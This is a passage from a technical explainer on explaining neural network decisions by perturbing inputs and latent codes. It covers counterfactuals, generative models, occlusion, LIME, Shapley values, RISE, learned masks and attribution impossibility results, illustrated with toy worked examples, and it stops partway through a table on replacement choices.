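# Explaining neural network decisions by changing inputs and latent codes

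## What it means to explain a decision by changing the input

A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of numerical weights, and reading those weights seldom explains why one photograph was labelled "malignant" and another "benign". Explainable AI is the research field that studies this problem. One experimental approach is to change the input, or a signal inside the network, then run the network again and compare the two outputs. The change can be a grey square over part of a photograph, a different word in a sentence, or a synthetic copy of an image with one attribute altered.

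Most of these experiments don't require knowing how the network works internally. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed one version for people subject to automated decisions, who may want to understand a refusal, contest it, or learn what would change the outcome next time. Engineers and auditors run similar experiments to find bugs and hidden biases. In all these experiments, the target model is the trained network whose decision needs explaining.

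### Four questions about one diagnosis

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. In one example, a classifier rated a lesion malignant, but gave a benign rating to a synthetic version of the same photograph with paler pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin.

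Someone faced with the "malignant" label can ask four different things about it:

- Which region of the photograph mattered? Cover the regions one at a time and record how far the score falls.
- What is the smallest change that would reverse the answer? Search among altered versions of the photograph for the closest one with the other label.
- Which attribute drives the score? Vary one attribute, such as the darkness of the pigment, hold the rest still, and repeat over many photographs.
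- Which internal signal carries the decision? Overwrite the output of some unit in the middle of the network and check whether the label changes.

The answers can differ. Covering the lesion may lower the score most, while the smallest change that reverses the label may be to erase a few spots outside it.

### Scores, boundaries and altered inputs

A classifier with two classes usually computes a single number, the logit $z$, before it gives a label. The logit can take any value, and the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. With more classes, the network computes one logit for each, and a similar function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The same change in a logit can look large or small when measured as a probability. Lowering the logit from 1 to −1 lowers the probability from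 0.73 to 0.27, but lowering the logit from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982. An auditor who looks only at probabilities may conclude that a change to the input did nothing, when the model was just very confident to begin with.

A toy classifier with two inputs is enough to define most of the other terms. Let $d$ be the darkness of a lesion's pigment, from 0 to 1, let $s$ be the number of brown spots on the surrounding skin, and let the logit be $z = 4d + 0.5s - 3$. A lesion with $d = 0.8$ and $s = 2$ has a logit of 1.2 and a malignancy probability of 0.77.

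A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, a latent code (defined below) or an internal activation, made to see how the output responds. Removing both spots lowers the logit by 1.0. Lightening the pigment to 0.3, the shade of a pale mole, lowers it by 2.0. Each drop can serve as an attribution, a score for how much one part of the input contributed to the output. The scores depend on the replacement. If the auditor had lightened the pigment only to 0.6, the drop would have been 0.8, and the spots would have looked more important.

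The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model switches from one label to the other, here the line $4d + 0.5s = 3$. A counterfactual is an altered input that is on the other side of this line but close to the original. Lightening the pigment to just under 0.5 produces one, as does removing both spots and lightening the pigment to just under 0.75. Removing the spots alone does not, because the probability is still 0.55. Which of the two counterfactuals is closer depends on how the distance measure weighs a spot against a shade of brown, and the model does not determine that weighting.

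*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) uses "alternative" for any input that produces a different output from the original input, and "counterfactual" only for the alternatives closest to the original, of which there may be several. Wachter and colleagues use "counterfactual" more loosely, and often prefer a varied set of nearby counterfactuals to the single nearest one. The looser usage is more practical for deep networks, because search algorithms rarely guarantee that they have found the closest alternative.

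If the auditor changes only the spots, their number must fall below −0.4 to change the decision. The formula still gives an output for such a value, although no photograph can contain a negative number of spots. The same problem is far larger for images. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has about $10^{1888}$ possible versions, and nearly all of them look like static. The data manifold is the small region in which realistic inputs lie. A network is trained only on examples from this region, so its outputs elsewhere can be close to arbitrary.

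This is one reason a search for the nearest image with a different label so often ends in an adversarial example, an input altered in a way that means nothing to people but changes the model's decision. In Freiesleben's formal definition, an adversarial example lies within a small distance of the original and receives a different, incorrect output. A counterfactual doesn't have to be an error, so a hypothetical digit classifier that never errs would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9, but no adversarial examples. Researchers still dispute how sharply the two concepts differ for real models.

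Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the standard search for an image counterfactual as

$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x,\tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \ \text{ and } \ \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $x$ is the original, $\tilde{x}$ the altered image, $d$ a distance, $f$ a score that is positive for the original class, and $\mathcal{M}$ the data manifold.

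### How generators turn codes into images

Nobody can write $\mathcal{M}$ as a formula for photographs, so researchers approximate it with a generator. This is a model, trained on many examples, that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic image. Changing the code and generating again gives an altered image that still looks real if the generator is good. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, by Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, surveys the three types of generator in common use.

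A variational autoencoder (VAE) joins two networks. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a probability distribution over codes, usually a mean and a spread for each number in the code. The decoder takes a code $z$ drawn from that distribution and rebuilds the image. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The expectation is high when the rebuilt image resembles the original. The $D_{KL}$ term measures how much the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ differs from a standard bell curve $p(z)$. Subtracting it keeps the codes of different images close together around the origin, so a code between those of two real images usually decodes to a plausible image, but it also usually makes decoded images blurry.

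A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two networks, but with opposed objectives. The generator $G$ turns a random code into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Training alternates between updates that make $D$ more accurate and updates to $G$ that make $D$ assign higher probabilities to $G$'s images. $G$ never receives real images, and its weights change only through $D$'s response to its output. GANs can produce finer detail than VAEs, but their training is unstable and sometimes collapses, leaving a generator that makes only a few kinds of image. StyleGAN, a GAN design common in this field, converts the code into a longer list of "style" numbers that control separate aspects of the image.

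During training of a diffusion model, a fixed procedure adds a little random noise to a real image at each of many steps, $x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\varepsilon$, until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo one step at a time. To generate an image, the model starts from fresh noise and applies the learned steps. That starting noise acts as the latent code, though in the basic design it has as many numbers as the image. Many samplers also add noise during generation, so the same starting noise can produce different images.

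Diffusion models also allow classifier guidance, in which each denoising step shifts the image slightly towards one that the classifier would assign to a chosen class. However, half-denoised images look unlike anything in an ordinary classifier's training data. Kirilenko and colleagues note that one can either train the classifier on noisy images or clean up each image before passing it to the classifier. Only the second option suits an audit, because retraining would replace the model being audited.

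To explain a decision about a real photograph, the auditor first needs to find the photograph's latent code, a step called inversion. A VAE has an encoder that does this, but a standard GAN doesn't, so the auditor can either search for the code by optimisation or train an encoder. In optimisation, the auditor starts from some code, generates an image, measures how it differs from the photograph, uses backpropagation to compute how each number in the code affects the difference, adjusts the code, and repeats. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, instead trained an encoder together with a StyleGAN generator, and required the rebuilt image both to resemble the original and to produce a similar response in the target model. With diffusion models, a common approach is to add noise to the photograph up to some intermediate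 level and denoise from there.

Inversion can fail without warning, since a generator cannot reproduce what its training images lacked. *Generative modeling for interpretable anomaly detection* uses this failure to find anomalies in medical scans. It trained StyleGAN2 networks on scans, inverted new ones by backpropagation, and treated a large reconstruction error as a sign that the scan held something unfamiliar, such as a needle. The same failure can mislead an auditor. If the target model reacted to a needle that is missing from the reconstruction, edits to the reconstruction explain a decision about a different image.

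A latent traversal moves the code $z$ step by step along one direction $v$, generating an image from $z + \alpha v$ for each value of $\alpha$ and recording the target model's output. Lang and colleagues raised and lowered each StyleGAN style number by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation and kept those that changed the classifier's prediction most. A traversal is easy to interpret when only one visible attribute changes. If two change together, such as eyeliner and skin tone, the direction is entangled, and the traversal alone doesn't show which one changed the score.

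### Three senses of "counterfactual"

In explainable AI, "counterfactual" mostly refers to a changed input to a fixed model. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. This claim is only about the model's output, and one can check it by running the model on both incomes. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, uses the word the same way for images, sentences and prompts, changing a few meaningful attributes, holding the others fixed, and comparing the results.

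In computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, a counterfactual is about what would have happened if a cause in the world had been different. It requires a structural causal model, which gives each variable an equation in terms of its direct causes and some unobserved background factors. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes the procedure in three steps: infer the background factors from what actually happened, replace the action, and predict the new outcome with the same equations. An example of a counterfactual question is "Would this patient have recovered without the aspirin?" Observing that people who take aspirin tend to recover does not answer it.

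In everyday life, people think "if only" when they feel regret or assign blame. Freiesleben, summarising psychology research, reports that people tend to imagine better outcomes rather than worse ones, and to change events that were exceptional, recent and under someone's control. The philosopher David Lewis gave a formal account of such statements, in which "if S had been the case, Q would have been" is true when Q holds in the possible world most similar to ours in which S holds. Researchers in explainable AI took the phrase "closest possible world" from this tradition, and they also face Lewis's unsolved problem of defining what makes two worlds similar.

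Changing an input can alter a classifier's prediction without showing, by itself, what causes the predicted outcome. Lang and colleagues found that thicker eyeliner in photographs of the eye raised a classifier's predicted chance of low haemoglobin, the blood measure used to diagnose anaemia, probably because eyeliner is a clue to sex. Suppose haemoglobin, in grams per decilitre, is $H = 15 - 1.5F + U$, where $F$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and $U$ stands for everything else, such as diet or illness. Sex also influences who wears eyeliner, but eyeliner does not appear in the equation for $H$.

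A woman with eyeliner has a measured value of 10.8, just under the classifier's cut-off of 11. Pearl's recipe gives $U = -2.7$, removes the eyeliner, and predicts $15 - 1.5 - 2.7 = 10.8$ again. Erasing the eyeliner from her photograph might lower the classifier's probability from 0.60 to 0.45 and change the label to "normal", although she would still be anaemic. Both answers are right, because Pearl's recipe predicts her measured value and editing the photograph tests how the classifier responds.

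Even when a model's predictions are accurate, changing an input does not necessarily show what the same change would do in real life. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) gives the example of a model that correctly predicts a person's 15% risk of stroke from age, profession, exercise and body mass. It would still be a mistake to choose a treatment by seeing which input lowers the prediction, because the model has learned only which values go together, and changing one of these things in life tends to change the others.

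The same work treats the loan as a subtler case. The model makes the lending decision, so changing the input predicts what the bank will do, but not whether the applicant will repay. If the model favours pet owners, buying a pet could secure the loan without changing the risk of default.

Medical papers can blur the difference between a question about the patient and a question about the classifier. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* asks, "If the subject had had diabetic retinopathy, how would the fundus image have looked?", which is about the patient. Its method uses a diffusion model guided by a classifier to produce a realistic retinal image with features that the classifier associates with the disease. Doctors may find such an image useful for teaching, but it does not predict how this patient's retina would have changed.

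### What a changed image adds to a heat map

The most common explanation of an image classifier is a saliency map, a heat map over the image that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output. As Lang and colleagues put it, such maps give the "where" of a decision and not the "what". If the map shows a bright band along the eyelid, the classifier could be responding to eyeliner, to pale skin at the lid's edge, or to the shape of the lid. If two images differ only in the eyeliner and get different scores, the classifier is responding to the eyeliner.

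Heat maps are even less useful when the relevant property has no location. Bender and colleagues mention colour and image quality. DeGrave and colleagues make a similar point about dermatology, where the signs doctors use overlap in one spot or spread across the whole image. Heat maps still have one advantage, because they need no generator and so a generator's mistakes cannot affect them.

Which experiments are possible depends on access. DeGrave and colleagues had to leave out several well-known dermatology models because the developers would not release the weights. An auditor limited to queries (submitting inputs and reading outputs) can still learn a good deal. Gradients make searches much more efficient because they give the effect of a tiny change in each input number, all at once. Experiments on internal signals require access to read and overwrite activations. Building a generator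 for image edits usually also requires the classifier's training data, or at least similar images. Lang and colleagues used the classifier's own training set.

| Question | Type of change | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which region mattered? | Mask, blur or replace one part at a time | Queries; gradients for many saliency maps |
| What smallest change reverses the answer? | Search over inputs or latent codes | Queries at least, gradients for speed; for realistic images, training data or similar images |
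| Which attribute drives the score? | Latent traversal, one direction at a time | Queries, plus training data or similar images; gradients if the target model guides the generator's training |
| Which internal signal carries it? | Remove or overwrite an activation | Activations, with permission to change them |

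## Removing parts of an input to see which ones mattered

Some methods hide regions of an image to see which ones mattered to the classifier. They differ in which combinations of regions they hide and in how they combine the resulting scores into one number per region. These choices matter most when an image contains more evidence than the classifier needs.

For example, a classifier might be given a photograph of two dogs on grass and output the probability that it contains a dog. Patch A of the photograph contains one dog and patch B contains the other. The probability is 0.9 if at least one dog is visible and 0.1 if neither is, regardless of the grass. For now, we assume that hiding a patch means painting it a neutral grey that doesn't itself affect the output, although in real networks the filling often does.

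### Hiding one patch at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded a classifier's output at each position. This procedure is occlusion. If $f(x)$ is the score of the original image and $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with patch $p$ covered, the attribution of the patch is

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p}).$$

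In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with a square sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the most active group of units in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong internal response to part of an image therefore doesn't prove that the decision depends on that part.

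The user chooses the size of the square and how far it moves each time. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) tested occlusion with a square 64 pixels wide that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the square has 21 positions in each direction, so the classifier has to process 441 masked images and the original.

In the photograph of two dogs, hiding A leaves the score at 0.9, so A gets an attribution of 0. B and the grass also get 0, so the map is blank, even though the dogs are the only reason for the high score. A square large enough to cover both dogs would lower the score by 0.8, but the auditor would have to try that size.

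### Fitting a simple model to random masks

Hiding several patches at once can reveal redundancy. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). For an image it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into $M$ superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw $N$ random masks. Each mask $z$ is a list of $M$ ones and zeros, and a zero means that the patch turns grey.
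3. Run the target model on every masked image.
4. Give each result a weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the masked image and the original and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. Images close to the original count most.
5. Fit a linear model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ that minimises the weighted squared error $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$, with at most $K$ patches allowed a coefficient other than zero.

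The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. To stay within the limit $K$, Ribeiro and colleagues first selected patches with the lasso, a regression method that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refitted the coefficients of the selected patches by least squares. They reported run times for $N = 5000$ samples, and explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes on the hardware of the time. When Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME for comparison, they used the 1,000 samples set in its public code.

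The kernel width can change the answer completely. Leave out the grass, use each of the four possible masks once, and let $D$ be the Euclidean distance between the mask and the mask that shows everything. Each dog then gets

$$\phi_A = \phi_B = 0.8\,\frac{q}{1+q}, \qquad q = e^{-1/\sigma^2}.$$

LIME gives each dog 0.4 with a very wide kernel, 0.22 with $\sigma = 1$, and 0.014 with $\sigma = 0.5$. As the kernel narrows, the mask that hides both dogs loses almost all its weight, and the value approaches 0, the same as occlusion gives. If the limit $K$ is 1, LIME keeps only one of the dogs, whichever happens to score higher in the random sample.

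A sum of separate contributions also cannot represent "A or B". With a very wide kernel, the best linear fit predicts 1.1 for the full photograph, 0.7 with one dog hidden and 0.3 with both hidden, while the true scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The fit accounts for two thirds of the variance in the scores, and a gap of that size is a hint that patches interact. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the scores on the sampled masks and showing the result to the user with the explanation. They also note that no choice of patches can explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia-toned pictures "retro".

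LIME also works on text, where it removes words instead of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. In one explanation, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The word was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The held-out messages came from the same collection, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

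### Sharing the score among the patches

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's weights were based on a rule of thumb. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, to derive different weights. Here the players are patches, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible.

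Start from a fully hidden image and reveal the patches one at a time in random order. Credit each patch with the change in score at the moment it appears. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over all sets of patches that leave out patch $i$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those patches appear before patch $i$. If dog A appears before dog B, A raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9 and gets a credit of 0.8, while B adds nothing. If B appears first, the credits swap. On average, each dog gets 0.4 and the grass gets 0.

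Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy means that the contributions and the score of the fully hidden image add up to the original score, here $0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9$. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a patch's effect stays the same or grows, regardless of which other patches are visible, its attribution must not fall. The proof assumes a given $v$, so two people can report different Shapley values, both correct, because they fill the hidden patches differently.

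Exact computation requires $v(S)$ for all $2^M$ sets of patches, about a million for 20 patches. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe anything beyond 20 features as generally infeasible. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, KernelSHAP, runs the same regression as LIME without the limit $K$ and with the weights

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)},$$

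where $|z|$ is the number of visible patches. The weight is infinite when everything or nothing is visible, which forces the linear model to match the true score in those two cases. With ten patches, a mask that shows one patch or nine has 70 times the weight of a mask that shows five. LIME, by contrast, gives little weight to a mask that shows only one patch, because the image is so far from the original. Over all possible masks, the KernelSHAP regression returns the exact Shapley values. In practice users run it on a sample.

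Lundberg and Lee call Shapley-based attributions SHAP. For models built from decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact Shapley values faster, without going through every set of features. Sarpong and Commey consider SHAP best suited to tabular data, such as credit records.

### Why 0 and 0.4 are both right

Occlusion measures how much the score falls when one dog is hidden and nothing else changes. Here the score does not fall, so 0 is correct. Shapley values divide the 0.8 gained by revealing the photograph between the two dogs, which are interchangeable, so 0.4 each is correct. Sarpong and Commey point out that the occlusion score is a single term of the Shapley sum, the one in which everything else is already visible. The Shapley value also includes the cases in which the other dog is still hidden.

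The two numbers are more informative together. Suppose a second classifier detects pairs of dogs, scoring 0.9 if both are visible and 0.1 otherwise. The Shapley values are again 0.4 each, because whichever dog is added second gets the whole 0.8 increase. But hiding either dog now lowers the score to 0.1, so occlusion gives each dog 0.8. Shapley values alone cannot show whether either dog is enough or both are necessary. Occlusion can, but it gives a redundant dog the same value, 0, as a patch of grass.

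### Averaging over random masks

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, replaces the regression with an average. The user runs the model on $N$ images under random masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$ and computes for each pixel $\lambda$

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{p\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value and $p$ is the probability that a pixel is visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a framework for comparing methods of this kind, gives a plain reading of the formula: $S(\lambda)$ estimates the mean prediction when the pixel is included.

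Petsiuk and colleagues drew each mask on a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, made each cell visible with probability one half, enlarged the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifted it by a random amount. Masking each pixel independently would create far too many possible masks, and the speckle could act like an adversarial example. They used 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. In one test, ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, which the network may have mistaken for a cow because its training data had few black sheep.

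In the photograph of two dogs, each dog gets 0.9, because the score is always 0.9 when that dog is visible. The grass gets 0.7, because three quarters of the masks that show the grass also show at least one dog. RISE scores therefore have no natural zero, and only the differences between regions are meaningful, here 0.2. With 100 masks, the random error in the grass's score has a standard deviation of about 0.085, which is large enough to obscure this difference. With 4,000 masks, it is 0.014. Dividing by the actual number of masks that show the grass, instead of the expected number $pN$, reduces the error at 100 masks to about 0.05 without more runs of the model.

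RISE needs only the model's output, not access to the network's internals. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, describes this as the method's main advantage. Users can also run all the masked images in parallel.

### Searching for the best mask

An auditor with access to gradients can search for one informative mask instead of sampling thousands of random ones. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and adjust these values by gradient descent. In their "deletion game", the search looks for the smallest removal that makes the score collapse:

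$$\min_m \; \lambda\,\|1-m\|_1 + f(x; m).$$

The first term grows with the removed area, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of area. The "preservation game" minimises $\lambda\|m\|_1 - f(x;m)$ to find the smallest region that keeps the score high.

The two games treat redundant evidence differently. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per dog, ignoring the grass. In the deletion game, the loss is 0.9 for removing nothing, 1.0 for removing one dog, and 0.3 for removing both, so the best mask removes both. In the preservation game, the loss is −0.7 for keeping both dogs and −0.8 for keeping one, so the best mask keeps either dog alone. A user who runs only the preservation game may see dog A highlighted and wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored dog B.

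A search by gradient descent can find a mask that fools the network without hiding any evidence, a risk that random sampling largely avoids. In Fong and Vedaldi's early attempts, one mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp shapes to the sky instead of covering the pole that the network was supposed to recognise. They dealt with this by learning a coarse mask and enlarging it, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and shifting the image by a few random pixels at each step. The search took 300 steps, each with a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to compute gradients.

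Editing the images directly provided another check on the masks. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon did lower the score for that label more than blurring the jar, possibly because the training pictures for that label contained more spoons than jars.

The area weight $\lambda$ is awkward to set because it trades area against score in units with no obvious meaning. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) replaces it with a fixed area. For each area, the search finds the mask that keeps the score highest, and the user then takes the smallest area that reaches a chosen score. The same approach works for deletion. In the photograph of two dogs, preserving an area the size of one dog is enough for a score of 0.9, while deleting that much has no effect. Plotting score against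 area for both preservation and deletion would reveal this redundancy.

| Method | Result for the two dogs | Question it answers | Model runs in published settings | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 each | Does hiding this patch alone lower the score? | 442 | Size and step of the square |
| LIME | 0 to 0.4 each, depending on $\sigma$ | Which weighted sum of patches best imitates the model near this image? | 1,000 to 5,000 | Segments, samples, kernel width, $K$ |
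| Shapley values | 0.4 each | How should the patches share the total change in score? | $2^M$ if exact; fewer with KernelSHAP | Segments, samples |
| RISE | 0.9 each, against 0.7 for grass | What is the mean score when this pixel is visible? | 4,000 to 8,000 | Grid, share visible, samples |
| Learned mask, deletion | Both dogs | What is the smallest removal that destroys the score? | 300 forward and backward passes | Price of area, smoothness |
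| Learned mask, preservation | Either dog | What is the smallest region that is enough? | 300 forward and backward passes | Price of area, smoothness |

### When a second run gives a different answer

LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE all depend on random draws, so running them again gives somewhat different attributions. Suppose an auditor estimates the Shapley values of the two dogs from ten random orders. In about a third of such runs, one dog comes first in at least seven of the ten orders. Its estimate is then 0.56 or more and the other dog's is 0.24 or less, so an auditor who saw only that run might report that that dog mattered more than twice as much. The standard deviation of each estimate is 0.13 with ten orders, 0.04 with a hundred and 0.013 with a thousand, since halving the error takes four times as many samples.

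The simplest way to measure this noise is to repeat the explanation about ten times with new random masks and compute the standard deviation of each patch's score. A difference between two patches' scores is not worth interpreting unless it is clearly larger than this standard deviation. If only the ranking matters, the auditor can compute the rank correlation between runs or count how many of the top five patches the runs share.

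An average score over a whole dataset doesn't show whether an individual map is reliable. Petsiuk and colleagues use a "deletion score" to measure how fast the output falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. They report a score of 0.1076 for RISE on ResNet50, averaged over the ImageNet validation set, with a standard deviation of only 0.0005 over three runs. Yet their paper also shows individual maps with obvious noise in the background.

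Changing the segments makes explanations unstable in a way that more samples cannot fix. Suppose the segmentation algorithm splits dog A into a front half and a back half, and the classifier recognises A only when both halves are visible. With three players instead of two, dog B's Shapley value rises from 0.4 to 0.53, and each half of A gets 0.13, or 0.27 in total. B now seems twice as important as A, although the photograph and the classifier have not changed. An auditor can test for this by repeating the explanation with several segmentations and trusting only the regions that stand out in most of them.

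In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how stable explanations are across inputs. They compute SHAP values for many sentences in a sentiment task, then average the cosine similarity between the values for pairs of sentences with the same label. A score near 1 means the attributions follow the same pattern. The researchers repeat the analysis on paraphrased sentences.

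A low score is harder to interpret because two reviews can be positive for different reasons and because, as Sakib and colleagues acknowledge, noise in the explanation method affects the score. Measuring the variation between repeated runs on the same sentence would show how much of the difference is noise.

Some instability comes from how the model responds to masked images. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that 99% of the images it labels "bee" with 99% confidence show bees. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, 2025) found that networks are often badly miscalibrated on masked inputs. Attributions computed from those probabilities are distorted no matter how many samples are used.

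The proposed remedy, ReCalX, divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax. It uses a separate temperature for each level of masking, fitted on masked validation examples. In the two-class case, a temperature of 3 turns a logit of 3 into 1 and lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.73. The ranking of the classes stays the same. In the paper's experiments, ReCalX made explanations more robust and better at identifying the features that matter for accuracy.

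The experiments support ReCalX better than the accompanying theorem about single explanations does, because at 95% confidence the theorem's upper bound on the mean squared distortion is about 4.9 or more, while for Shapley values of a probability this distortion cannot exceed 4. ReCalX also has a drawback for auditors. If a hospital acts on the raw probability, for example by referring every patient above 0.8, an explanation of the recalibrated probabilities describes a slightly different system from the one the hospital uses.

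Retraining can also change the ranking. When two features nearly always occur together, two equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one network relies more on feature A and the other on B, a faithful ranking has to differ between them, while a stable one has to be the same. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves A and B unranked, which makes it incomplete. The core proof takes four lines, and the paper includes a version checked by the proof assistant Lean.

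Different methods also often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output number and use the same segments, then that they fill hidden parts in the same way, and finally that each result is close to what a much larger sample would give. A disagreement is worth reporting only if it remains after all these checks. Even then, the methods may be measuring different things, as with the 0 and 0.4 for each dog.

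### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for complete and linear methods, even exact attributions may fail to answer the question an auditor cares about. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its average score over some baseline inputs. It is linear if the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of the attributions for each model. The paper's examples are SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Occlusion is not complete, as the two zeros for the dogs show.

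The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough that a model's behaviour close to the input can vary while its behaviour further away compensates. Neural networks easily satisfy this. The baseline inputs must also reach beyond the neighbourhood the question is about.

A model with one input shows why these conditions matter. Let $d$ be the darkness of a skin lesion, with a value of 0.5 for the patient and 0 for the baseline. The auditor wants to know whether a slightly darker lesion would get a higher score. In model 1, the score is $2d$. In model 2, the score rises from 0 to 2 as $d$ goes from 0 to 0.25, then falls by 4 per unit of $d$. Both models give the patient a score of 1 and the baseline a score of 0. A complete method must therefore give darkness an attribution of 1 in both models, even though a slightly darker lesion would get a higher score in model 1 and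 a lower score in model 2.

"Random guessing" describes how well someone can answer such a yes-or-no question from the attributions alone. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when it is no. Each is calculated for the model in the class that gives the lowest value. A person who ignores the attributions and says "yes" with probability $q$ has sensitivity $q$ and specificity $1-q$, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no method of interpreting a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total. In the example, an auditor who sees the attribution of 1 and says "yes" with probability $q$ is right about model 1 with probability $q$ and about model 2 with probability $1-q$.

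The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP values are random or that they mislead for most trained networks. It also doesn't show that the two properties conflict, since SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but that description fits *The Attribution Impossibility* better. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, since neither is complete in general.

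Running the model on changed inputs avoids the problem. To learn whether a darker lesion gets a higher score, the auditor can darken it slightly and run the model again. For a question about a whole neighbourhood of inputs, the auditor can sample many points from it, and the answer becomes more reliable as the sample grows. Some questions need only a few runs. For the photograph of two dogs, four runs are enough to show that either dog alone is sufficient for the classifier's prediction.

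## Choosing what to put in place of the removed part

The example of the two dogs assumed that a grey patch doesn't itself affect the output, but in real networks it often does. Most networks need a value for every input, so an auditor who removes a region has to replace it with something, and the attribution depends on the replacement.

The toy skin classifier with the logit $z = 4d + 0.5s - 3$ shows how much the choice of replacement matters. The original lesion, with $d = 0.8$ and $s = 2$, has a logit of 1.2. If the auditor "removes" the pigment by painting the lesion black, $d$ becomes 1 and the logit rises by 0.8, as if the pigment had been evidence against cancer. Blurring the lesion into the surrounding skin might set $d$ to 0.7, which lowers the logit by 0.4. Using the dataset mean, $d = 0.5$, lowers it by 1.2, and using the colour of pale skin, $d = 0.1$, lowers it by 2.8. Erasing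 the two spots lowers the logit by 1.0, so for the same classifier, the spots matter more than the pigment if the auditor blurs and less if the auditor uses the mean.

### What each replacement makes the score mean

| Replacement | What the score then measures | Main weakness |
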